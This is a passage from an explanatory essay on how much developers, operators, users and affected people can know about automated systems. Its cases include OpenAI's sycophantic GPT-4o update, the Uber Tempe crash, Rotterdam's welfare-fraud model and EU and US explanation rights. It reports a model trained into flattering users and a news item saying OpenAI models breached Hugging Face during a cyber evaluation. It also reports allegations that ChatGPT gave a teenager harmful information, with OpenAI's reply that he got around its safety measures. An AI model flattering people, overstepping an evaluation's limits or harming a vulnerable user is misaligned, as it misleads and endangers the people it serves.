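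The ratings then entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers, software scores them on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and the weight of each one shape how the model behaves. With a primary signal $r_p$ and a user-rating signal $r_u$, the total reward might be

$$R = w\,r_p + (1-w)\,r_u.$$

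Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 with users, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of the primary signal, $w$ | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

If one team's change lowers $w$ from 0.8 to 0.7, the frank answer still wins in that team's test. The same happens if another team separately tests a change with the same effect. When the company combines the two changes, $w$ falls to 0.6 and training begins to favour flattery. OpenAI's explanation follows this pattern. Engineers had tested changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

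Before the launch, the update generally did well on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance.

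The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over these impressions. It later called this "the wrong call", though that is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how much their unease should have counted at the time.

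The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI took longer to understand the cause. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The account of 2 May added the weakened primary signal and the combined effect of the changes. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. It called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It reported no test in which engineers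 removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered.

A company's account of its own failure deserves some suspicion. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it overruled testers who were uneasy, so that part is fairly credible. Its explanation of what caused the failure is weaker, and outsiders cannot check it without the reward signals and their weights.

The table traces the update from the ratings to the people who used it. Its last column is partly inferred from how such a process works.

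| Stage | What people there can observe | What they take on trust | What nobody records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting ratings | Which answers got a thumbs-up | That people approve of good answers | Why each person pressed the button |
| Training | Reward scores, and the effect of each change tested alone | That the signals reward the intended behaviour | The reason for each of the resulting parameters |
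| Deciding to launch | Test scores, A/B results and testers' impressions | That the tests cover what matters | How sycophantic the model is, without a test for it |
| Deployment | Usage and feedback across many users | That problems will show up in these figures | What most people did after taking the advice |
| Use | One's own conversations | That the company has checked the current version | What the previous version would have answered |

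Users also had to rely on OpenAI to tell them about important changes. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it, and it gave too little detail in its release notes about what had changed. OpenAI, in turn, didn't fully know how people were using ChatGPT. It wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

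### The problem of many hands

The engineers who added the ratings, the testers who felt uneasy and the researchers who studied emotional reliance each knew something relevant. Someone who combined what they knew might have thought to test for flattery, but OpenAI does not report that anyone did.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called a related difficulty the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a system, it becomes hard to say who should answer for the harm it does. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes one of Nissenbaum's examples, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. In the 1980s, if a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not. The technician would then give another dose. Six known accidents involved massive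 overdoses. The large number of programmers and executives who had helped develop the machine obscured the responsibility of key individuals.

Knowledge of a system can be scattered among many people, as responsibility is in Nissenbaum's problem. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among people who build music recommendation systems in the United States. In *Knowing Algorithms* (2013), he argued that such a system is a large network of parts that many people continually adjust, test and replace, rather than a single hidden mechanism. An outsider who asks to see "the algorithm" may therefore be asking for something that no employee could hand over. Different users may also be getting different test versions at the same time, so an outsider can describe one version correctly and be wrong about another.

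### What Facebook's engineers could say about a user's data

In March 2022, two Facebook engineers testified under oath about this kind of ignorance. Users had sued the company after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data about millions of people from the site. The plaintiffs wanted all the data Facebook held about them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022), Facebook had handed over more than a million pages, mostly from its "Download Your Information" tool, which any user can run. Its lawyers acknowledged that it held other data, including some it had generated itself and some from third parties.

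The court had appointed a technical expert, Daniel Garrie, to settle the dispute. According to The Intercept (2022), he asked the engineers what some 55 of Facebook's internal systems stored. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that there was "a single person that exists who could answer that question", and said that answering it would take a significant team effort. Garrie thought that someone must have a diagram. Zarashaw replied that Facebook's engineers rarely produced such documents and that "the code is its own design document often". When Garrie asked how to find out which systems held data that Facebook had inferred about users, Zarashaw said he didn't know.

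Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that it was unsurprising that no single engineer could know where all user data was stored. That is a fair point about any large company, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the engineers had also described a lack of documents. Without documents, a team has to reconstruct what no individual remembers.

An internal document from 2021, not written for a court, supports the testimony. According to the document, Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data", and so could not confidently promise not to use certain data for certain purposes. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reported that the document compared user data to a bottle of ink in which many kinds of data were already mixed.

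Even when nobody knows the answer, someone may be able to find it. After months of hearings, Facebook used a classification tool to identify 11,051 tables in one of its data stores that might contain the plaintiffs' data. In July 2022, Garrie ordered the company to disclose the column names of all 11,051 tables. He also ordered it to search 500 of them, half chosen by each side, and determine how much of the data it found there it had not already produced. The sample covered fewer than one table in twenty, but it could show whether a fuller search was worthwhile.

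There was also reason to doubt Facebook's claims about what it could not do. In February 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria found that the company and its law firm had made a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the plaintiffs. His *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) required them to pay $925,078.51. One of the four areas of misconduct he relied on concerned the plaintiffs' attempts to learn what Facebook had collected about them. Facebook therefore had an interest in making the search look hopeless. The engineers' testimony may still be true, but the leaked document is better evidence of real confusion than the company's arguments in court.

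The testimony does not fit neatly into any of Burrell's three sources of opacity. The engineers had access to the code and the skill to read it, and the question was where Facebook kept its data, which does not depend on how a trained network represents anything. To answer it, Facebook needed an inventory of its data, which better interpretability tools would not have provided.

### What the operator could see in Tempe

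Operators may know little about how a system works, yet they have to notice when it is about to fail. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the collision. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a log of what the software was doing while the operator looked down.

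| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | First detection: a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down, as she had been since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, either stationary or travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary and then travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
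| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second wait begins | Looking down; she looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator takes control | Steering left at 39 mph |

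The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each time it relabelled Herzberg as she walked across the road, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The published log records when each label changed but not what in the sensor data caused the change. Investigators could still explain much of the crash without explaining the classifier. They identified discarding the history as a serious design fault, because it would have been dangerous whatever caused the labels to change.

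The operator could see none of these changes. While the car was moving, her tablet showed its progress along the route. The software did not alert her when it first detected Herzberg, or when it recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The alarm came a second later, too late for anyone to stop.

The operator could have seen Herzberg. NTSB investigators found that nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat during the last 5.6 seconds before impact. In a reconstruction under the same lighting, a police officer driving towards the spot could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though his task was easier than the operator's because he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators warned that visibility at the scene was considerably better than the recording suggests, so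 judging the operator from the video alone would be too lenient.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In the final three minutes, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

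Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). She was not watching the road on either account, but the streaming records prove only that the show was playing, and the inward-facing camera did not show what she was looking at. The NTSB nevertheless named distraction by her personal phone in its finding of probable cause.

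### What Uber had decided beforehand

The company had made several choices that left more depending on her attention:

- In autumn 2017, it replaced two operators per car with one. Uber said that this let it run more cars and that the new tablet had simplified the second person's job of noting unusual events.
- It switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands.
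- It made the software wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking.
- If the permitted braking could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

Each choice had a reason. For example, a car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a crash behind it. But Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limits and rarely checked whether she was watching the road. It had video from inside the cars, and between April 2017 and February 2018 its checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber fired half and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

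Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. Uber later found ways to run Volvo's system alongside its own, removed the one-second wait and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. It also went back to two operators. Uber could have made at least some of these changes before the crash.

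Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

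The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, described a wider set of causes. It found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause, and that contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient supervision of such tests, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

### The moral crumple zone

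Elish calls a person in the operator's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning came back. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the aircraft's signals also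 misled them about which actions helped. Elish found that American news coverage concentrated on the pilots and left the other causes for later in the story.

Elish saw the same pattern in Tempe. Within days of the crash, the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator, Vasquez. Elish relied on the NTSB's preliminary report. The final report found that Vasquez probably could have prevented the death, which makes the case harder to classify. The Air France pilots were misreading confusing instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and was not looking at it.

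The concept still applies if we use it to ask who else had control, without assuming the operator was innocent. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. People who watch a machine do well for hours tend to stop watching closely, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of it and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. An employer that gives one person a job people are known to do badly has some responsibility when she does it badly, but the criminal case penalised only Vasquez.

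An operator's control also depends on what the system shows her. If the tablet had shown that the software kept reclassifying something ahead, an attentive operator would have had another reason to brake. This might not have helped Vasquez, since a warning on a screen is useful only to someone looking at it. An alarm the first time the classification changed might have made her look up, but people learn to ignore alarms that are often false.

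### What users believe about the system

Unlike operators, users have sometimes not known that a machine was making choices for them. In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users. More than half did not know that software was selecting which of their friends' posts they saw. Some had assumed that friends were hiding posts from them or had lost interest, and learned that the software was responsible when the researchers showed them the posts Facebook had left out.

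Researchers call users' informal explanations of how a system works folk theories. A person with a false folk theory can still use the product without trouble, and may never find out that the theory is wrong. In this case, the harm was that people formed mistaken beliefs about their friends.

People who use chatbots now know they are dealing with software, but they may misjudge how it will behave, even when they write its instructions. Millions of people create personalised chatbots as tutors, coaches or companions by describing the character they want. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, working with Anthony Baez and Sheer Karny, found that people consistently overestimated their chatbots' good traits and underestimated potentially harmful ones, such as sycophancy (*3 Questions*, MIT News, 2026).

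The team built an interface that shows people measurements from inside the model before the first conversation. For each trait, the researchers record the model's activations when its instructions call for the trait and when they call for the opposite. The difference gives a direction,

$$v = a_{\text{trait}} - a_{\text{opposite}}.$$

When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the software measures how far the resulting activations $a$ lie along this direction:

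$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose sycophantic instructions produce the activation (3, 1) and the opposite instructions produce (1, 1). The direction is then (2, 0), and the two sets of instructions score 3 and 1 along it. If a user's instructions produce (2.5, 4), they score 2.5, which is three-quarters of the way towards sycophancy. The interface shows such scores for several traits in a circular diagram.

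This gives ordinary users information that only researchers had before, while users can still rewrite the instructions. But they have to trust that each label is right. If the sycophantic examples also happened to be more cheerful, the direction would partly measure cheerfulness, and a cheerful but honest tutor would get a worrying sycophancy score. The display also takes its measurement before the chatbot says anything, so the scores cannot include what happens later in a long conversation. The best test of the display is whether its scores predict what the chatbot later does.

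For a model whose weights are not public, the company would have to provide these measurements, because they require access to the activations.

The ChatGPT update is a reason to be careful about users' judgements of sycophancy. The people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to launch it. They could reliably report whether they enjoyed its answers, but nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the model would have agreed with them if they had said the opposite. A user could find out by presenting the same dispute from opposite sides in two separate conversations.

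### What developers tell everyone else

Much of what operators and users can know depends on what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and what happens after release, including how people use their models.

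The fall is real for some companies but hard to measure overall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition of the index was the first to change the original criteria, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. The index also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Their addition does not explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, although the new criteria may explain part of that drop.

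The differences between companies in the same year are easier to interpret. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM came first. Since all the companies faced the same criteria, a gap of 60 points suggests that many of them could disclose far more than they do. However, seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). This complicates the comparison, because a company that helps prepare its report can point to information that outsiders might miss.

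The index measures only disclosure, so a low score may mean that a company is withholding information or that it never recorded it, as with many of Facebook's data flows. Disclosure rules can fix the first problem, but the second requires a rule that companies keep records.

Developers are not always the first to make a failure public. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published an account of an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause.

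## What a person harmed by a decision can find out

In 2021, welfare-fraud investigators in Rotterdam opened a case on Pepita Ceelie, who is chronically ill and lives on benefits. The city's risk-scoring algorithm had selected her, according to *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), an investigation by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, republished by the Pulitzer Center. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150, which was for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing, as they had in an earlier case in 2015.

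People harmed by a decision usually start with the outcome, some letters, and facts about their own lives that the system never recorded. Ceelie knew what the €150 was for, which no engineer could have learned from the model, but she didn't know her score or which facts about her had produced it.

People can also be wrong about whether a machine was involved. Rotterdam's algorithm flagged at most a third of the people the city investigated each year, and external auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. A man the reporters call Oran spent three years fighting a fraud accusation over a loan from a relative. He won, and the city refunded €6,000, but he never learned from the case why the city had picked him. When he obtained his file, it showed that the city had investigated him because it was checking single men, not because of his score from the algorithm, which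 was in the top 15%.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

Lighthouse Reports asked governments across Europe to disclose how models like this one work. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes nearly two years of requests and negotiations, after which only Rotterdam, out of dozens of cities, gave the reporters full access. The city released the source code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and finally the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The reporters then found real rows of the data, without names, in the code behind the charts, and the city confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake.

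The model is a gradient boosting machine, a collection of small decision trees that training builds one after another, each correcting errors left by those before it. Rotterdam's had 500 trees. Each asks up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether she is a woman, and ends in a number. If $t_k(x)$ is the number that tree $k$ gives person $x$, the risk score is

$$s(x) = g\bigl(t_1(x) + t_2(x) + \dots + t_{500}(x)\bigr),$$

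where $g$ scales the total to lie between 0 and 1. Anyone can read one tree, but all 500 contain up to 4,500 questions. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score, treated the top tenth as high-risk and investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list.

The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. Of these, 54 recorded caseworkers' opinions. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the software turned any general comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0. "Shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes went into the model. A woman who read her file would see the comment, but not how it affected her score.

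The model learned from 12,707 earlier investigations, about half of which had found a violation, compared with about 21% of random checks. Many of the earlier cases began with anonymous tips or with checks on a whole category of people, so the data partly reflected whom the city already suspected. Honest mistakes on forms also counted as fraud in the data. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, yet age affected the score more than any other input.

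Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If that means it found 1.5 times as many violations, about 68 of every 100 people it flagged had not broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". Auditors criticised the city for never checking whether its algorithms did better than the human procedures they replaced.

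### What the reporters established about groups

Braun and colleagues tested each input in two ways. Simple statistical parity asks whether members of two groups, as they appear in the data, are equally likely to be high-risk:

$$P(d=1 \mid G=1) = P(d=1 \mid G=0),$$

where $d=1$ means a high-risk score and $G$ is the group. Controlled statistical parity asks the same about people who are alike in every other characteristic, $C$:

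$$P(d=1 \mid G=1,\, C=c) = P(d=1 \mid G=0,\, C=c).$$

For the controlled test, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores then had to come from gender alone.

| Comparison | People as they are in the data | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of women compared with men | 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
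| Share of parents flagged, compared with everyone | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times, for one child |
| Chance of being flagged without having passed the Dutch requirement, compared with having passed it | Almost twice | More than 1.5 times |

Most of the gap for parents came from other traits common among parents, such as a past relationship. For women, other characteristics hid part of the effect of gender. The effects also add up. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged people more than five times as often as when they gave everyone that of a single Dutch man.

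The controlled results are strong evidence about the model because the reporters themselves changed the inputs. Some of the altered profiles were implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child, but a second set of artificial data gave mostly similar results.

The tests can't show whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men, because the city would not share which of the flagged people had actually broken a rule. Women might have been flagged more often because they broke more rules, because earlier investigators had looked harder at them, or because of a quirk in the data. A discrimination claim may not require knowing which. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on grounds of origin, and Rotterdam later acknowledged that its language inputs were an unacceptable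 stand-in for migrant background.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified such biases before using the model, by examining its categories and their history in the Dutch welfare system. The list of inputs would certainly have been enough to raise the alarm about gender and language. It would not have shown how much each one mattered. Being single, for instance, had little effect on the score, while the length of a person's last relationship had more. They also write that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the reporting, but the city had stopped using it in 2021.

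### What they could not tell Ceelie

The reporters built a version of the model that let people enter their own details. All 315 inputs start at average values. Ceelie changed hers one at a time.

| What Ceelie entered | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.3483 |
| No plan for finding work | 0.4174 |
| 20 years in the same home | 0.3891 |
| A home outside central Rotterdam | Above 0.4 |
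| Female instead of male | 0.5123 |
| Further details, including an adult son and a divorce | 0.643 |

She asked about her son, who doesn't live with her, "What does he have to do with this?" The score of 0.643 is not the one in the city's records, so the table may not show why the city investigated her. Any input she didn't enter stayed at the average, and the real values would have included caseworkers' opinions that she may never have seen.

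The size of each step also depends on the order in which Ceelie entered her details. A tree can use information about children for women and about language for men, so the effect of switching gender depends on the other details entered. The switch probably raised her score by several times the average effect of almost 0.02. An average of 0.02 could mean that gender adds 0.02 for everyone, or that it adds 0.10 for half of people and subtracts 0.06 for the other half. She could therefore learn little about her own case from the group results.

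To find out what put her on the list, someone would need her record as it stood when the city ranked her, and that year's cut-off score. They could then change one input at a time and see which changes moved her score below the cut-off. The reporters probably had the right version of the model, since theirs was in use in 2020 and 2021. But they didn't have her record, an ordinary document, and understanding the model's 500 trees better would not have made up for that.

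Even with her record, an explanation would cover only the model. It might establish that having a son put her over the threshold, but not whether parents in Rotterdam really break the rules more often.

### The European right to an explanation

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can obtain the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps to interpret the law but creates no rights. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether the GDPR contains a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

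The EU's highest court addressed this in February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the EU court what information the company had to provide.

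According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. Rotterdam could not meet this standard by sending Ceelie 500 decision trees.

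The court wants an explanation that is faithful to the model and that an ordinary person can follow. It suggests a counterfactual explanation, in which the company says to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. But several counterfactuals can be true at once. A model like Rotterdam's might not have flagged a woman if she had had a plan for finding work, or if she had been a man. Only the second gives her grounds for a discrimination claim, so the organisation writing the explanation has an incentive to choose the first.

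The ruling also limits a company's ability to refuse access by citing trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the person may see. A country cannot have a law that generally denies access when a trade secret is at stake. CK might therefore never see everything, but an authority or court independent of the company would. The Court of Justice interpreted the law and left the Austrian court to decide her case.

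The right's biggest gap is in which decisions it covers. Rotterdam's director of income said that human consultants always assessed the people the model flagged and decided whether to remove benefits, which would mean the decision about benefits was not fully automated. A claimant could argue that the ranking was itself a decision. The Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether that reasoning covers a list of people to investigate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right will be effective, partly because so many automated decisions fall outside it.

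### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human makes the decision on the basis of a system's output. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person affected by the decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

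The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, with one category exempt. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR's explanation does (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

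The start date of the right in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is confusing. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) said the right would apply from 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, keeps that date as the Act's general start date but postpones three sections to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is not in any of those sections. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that provisions the amendments didn't postpone apply from August 2026.

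Article 86 appears to be in force already, but the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a deployer can argue that no system counts as high-risk and that Article 86 therefore covers nothing. Relying on the article before December 2027 would be unwise.

Some people will have to wait longer, because the Act applies to most high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. If a city put a fraud model like Rotterdam's into service in 2027 and didn't significantly change its design, the people it flagged might have no right under Article 86 for three years.

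### Reasons, scores and secrets in American courts

In the United States, what people can find out depends much more on the kind of decision. People refused credit have one of the clearest rights. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle them to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender must name the factors that counted, even if their connection with repaying a loan is not obvious, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

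In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in guidance that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. It added in 2023 that ticking the nearest box on a sample form is not enough if the box doesn't match the real reason. Withdrawing the guidance would not remove the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

A lender that uses a complex model needs a method for working out the principal reasons for a refusal. Some methods attribute part of a decision to an input that the model never uses, as the example of income and postcode showed. A notice based on such a method could name that input as a reason for the refusal. The applicant could not tell, because the notice would look as specific as an accurate one.

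A criminal defendant may be unable to find out how a risk score used at sentencing was calculated. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his risk scores from COMPAS, a program whose developer would not reveal how it weighed its inputs. Loomis argued that this secrecy denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed, because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

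The court did restrict judges' use of the scores. A score must not determine the sentence, and reports containing one must carry warnings, including that the company has kept its method secret. The court also acknowledged that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals. Its reasoning is weakest where the court treats checking the inputs as a substitute for checking the calculation. If the company had mistakenly given age twice its intended weight, Loomis's score would be wrong even if every answer on his form were correct.

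The Houston school district rated teachers with scores that the software company SAS calculated from their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers whose scores were low. The teachers could not see the code or recalculate their scores, and the district didn't check the scores either. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas ruled that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct.

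The case settled before trial, so that ruling was not a final finding that the district had violated the teachers' rights. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the teachers could not verify them. Loomis could dispute the Wisconsin judge's other reasons for his sentence without knowing how COMPAS worked, whereas a teacher dismissed because of a score has little else to dispute.

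### When the harm is a conversation

People who sue over harm from a chatbot often have far more of the system's output than Ceelie did. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT after he died in April. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him harmful information, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept the conversations going when it should have stopped them.

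A complete transcript can establish what the model wrote and in what order. Excerpts are weaker evidence because the surrounding messages can change how a reply reads. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that the complaint's excerpts lacked context, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safety measures. Like the complaint's allegations, these were one party's assertions, and at that stage no court had made findings about what caused his death.

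A transcript doesn't show what the company knew. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations. An amended version alleges that the company had weakened its rules for such conversations in the year before he died. Company records could confirm or refute both claims, and could also show which version of the model he was using, its standing instructions, what it had stored about him from earlier conversations, and what testers had reported. Some possible causes can be ruled out by date alone. For example, the update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, came out about two weeks after Adam's death, so it could not have influenced his conversations.

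Neither the transcript nor the records would show why the model wrote a particular sentence. A harmful reply soon after a rule change suggests that the change caused it, but the model might have written the same thing under the old rule. To find out, engineers would have to run the same version of the model on the same conversation with and without the change, many times each, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If the harmful reply appeared in 30 of 100 runs under the new rule and 5 of 100 under the old one, the change clearly made it more likely. The engineers still could not rule out that this particular reply would have appeared without the change.

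A court can often decide such a case without that answer. It can ask whether the company foresaw the danger, whether it took reasonable precautions, and whether such precautions would probably have prevented the harm. The people who made those decisions can testify about them, and documents they wrote at the time may contradict their testimony.

### Knowing the cause or having grounds to object

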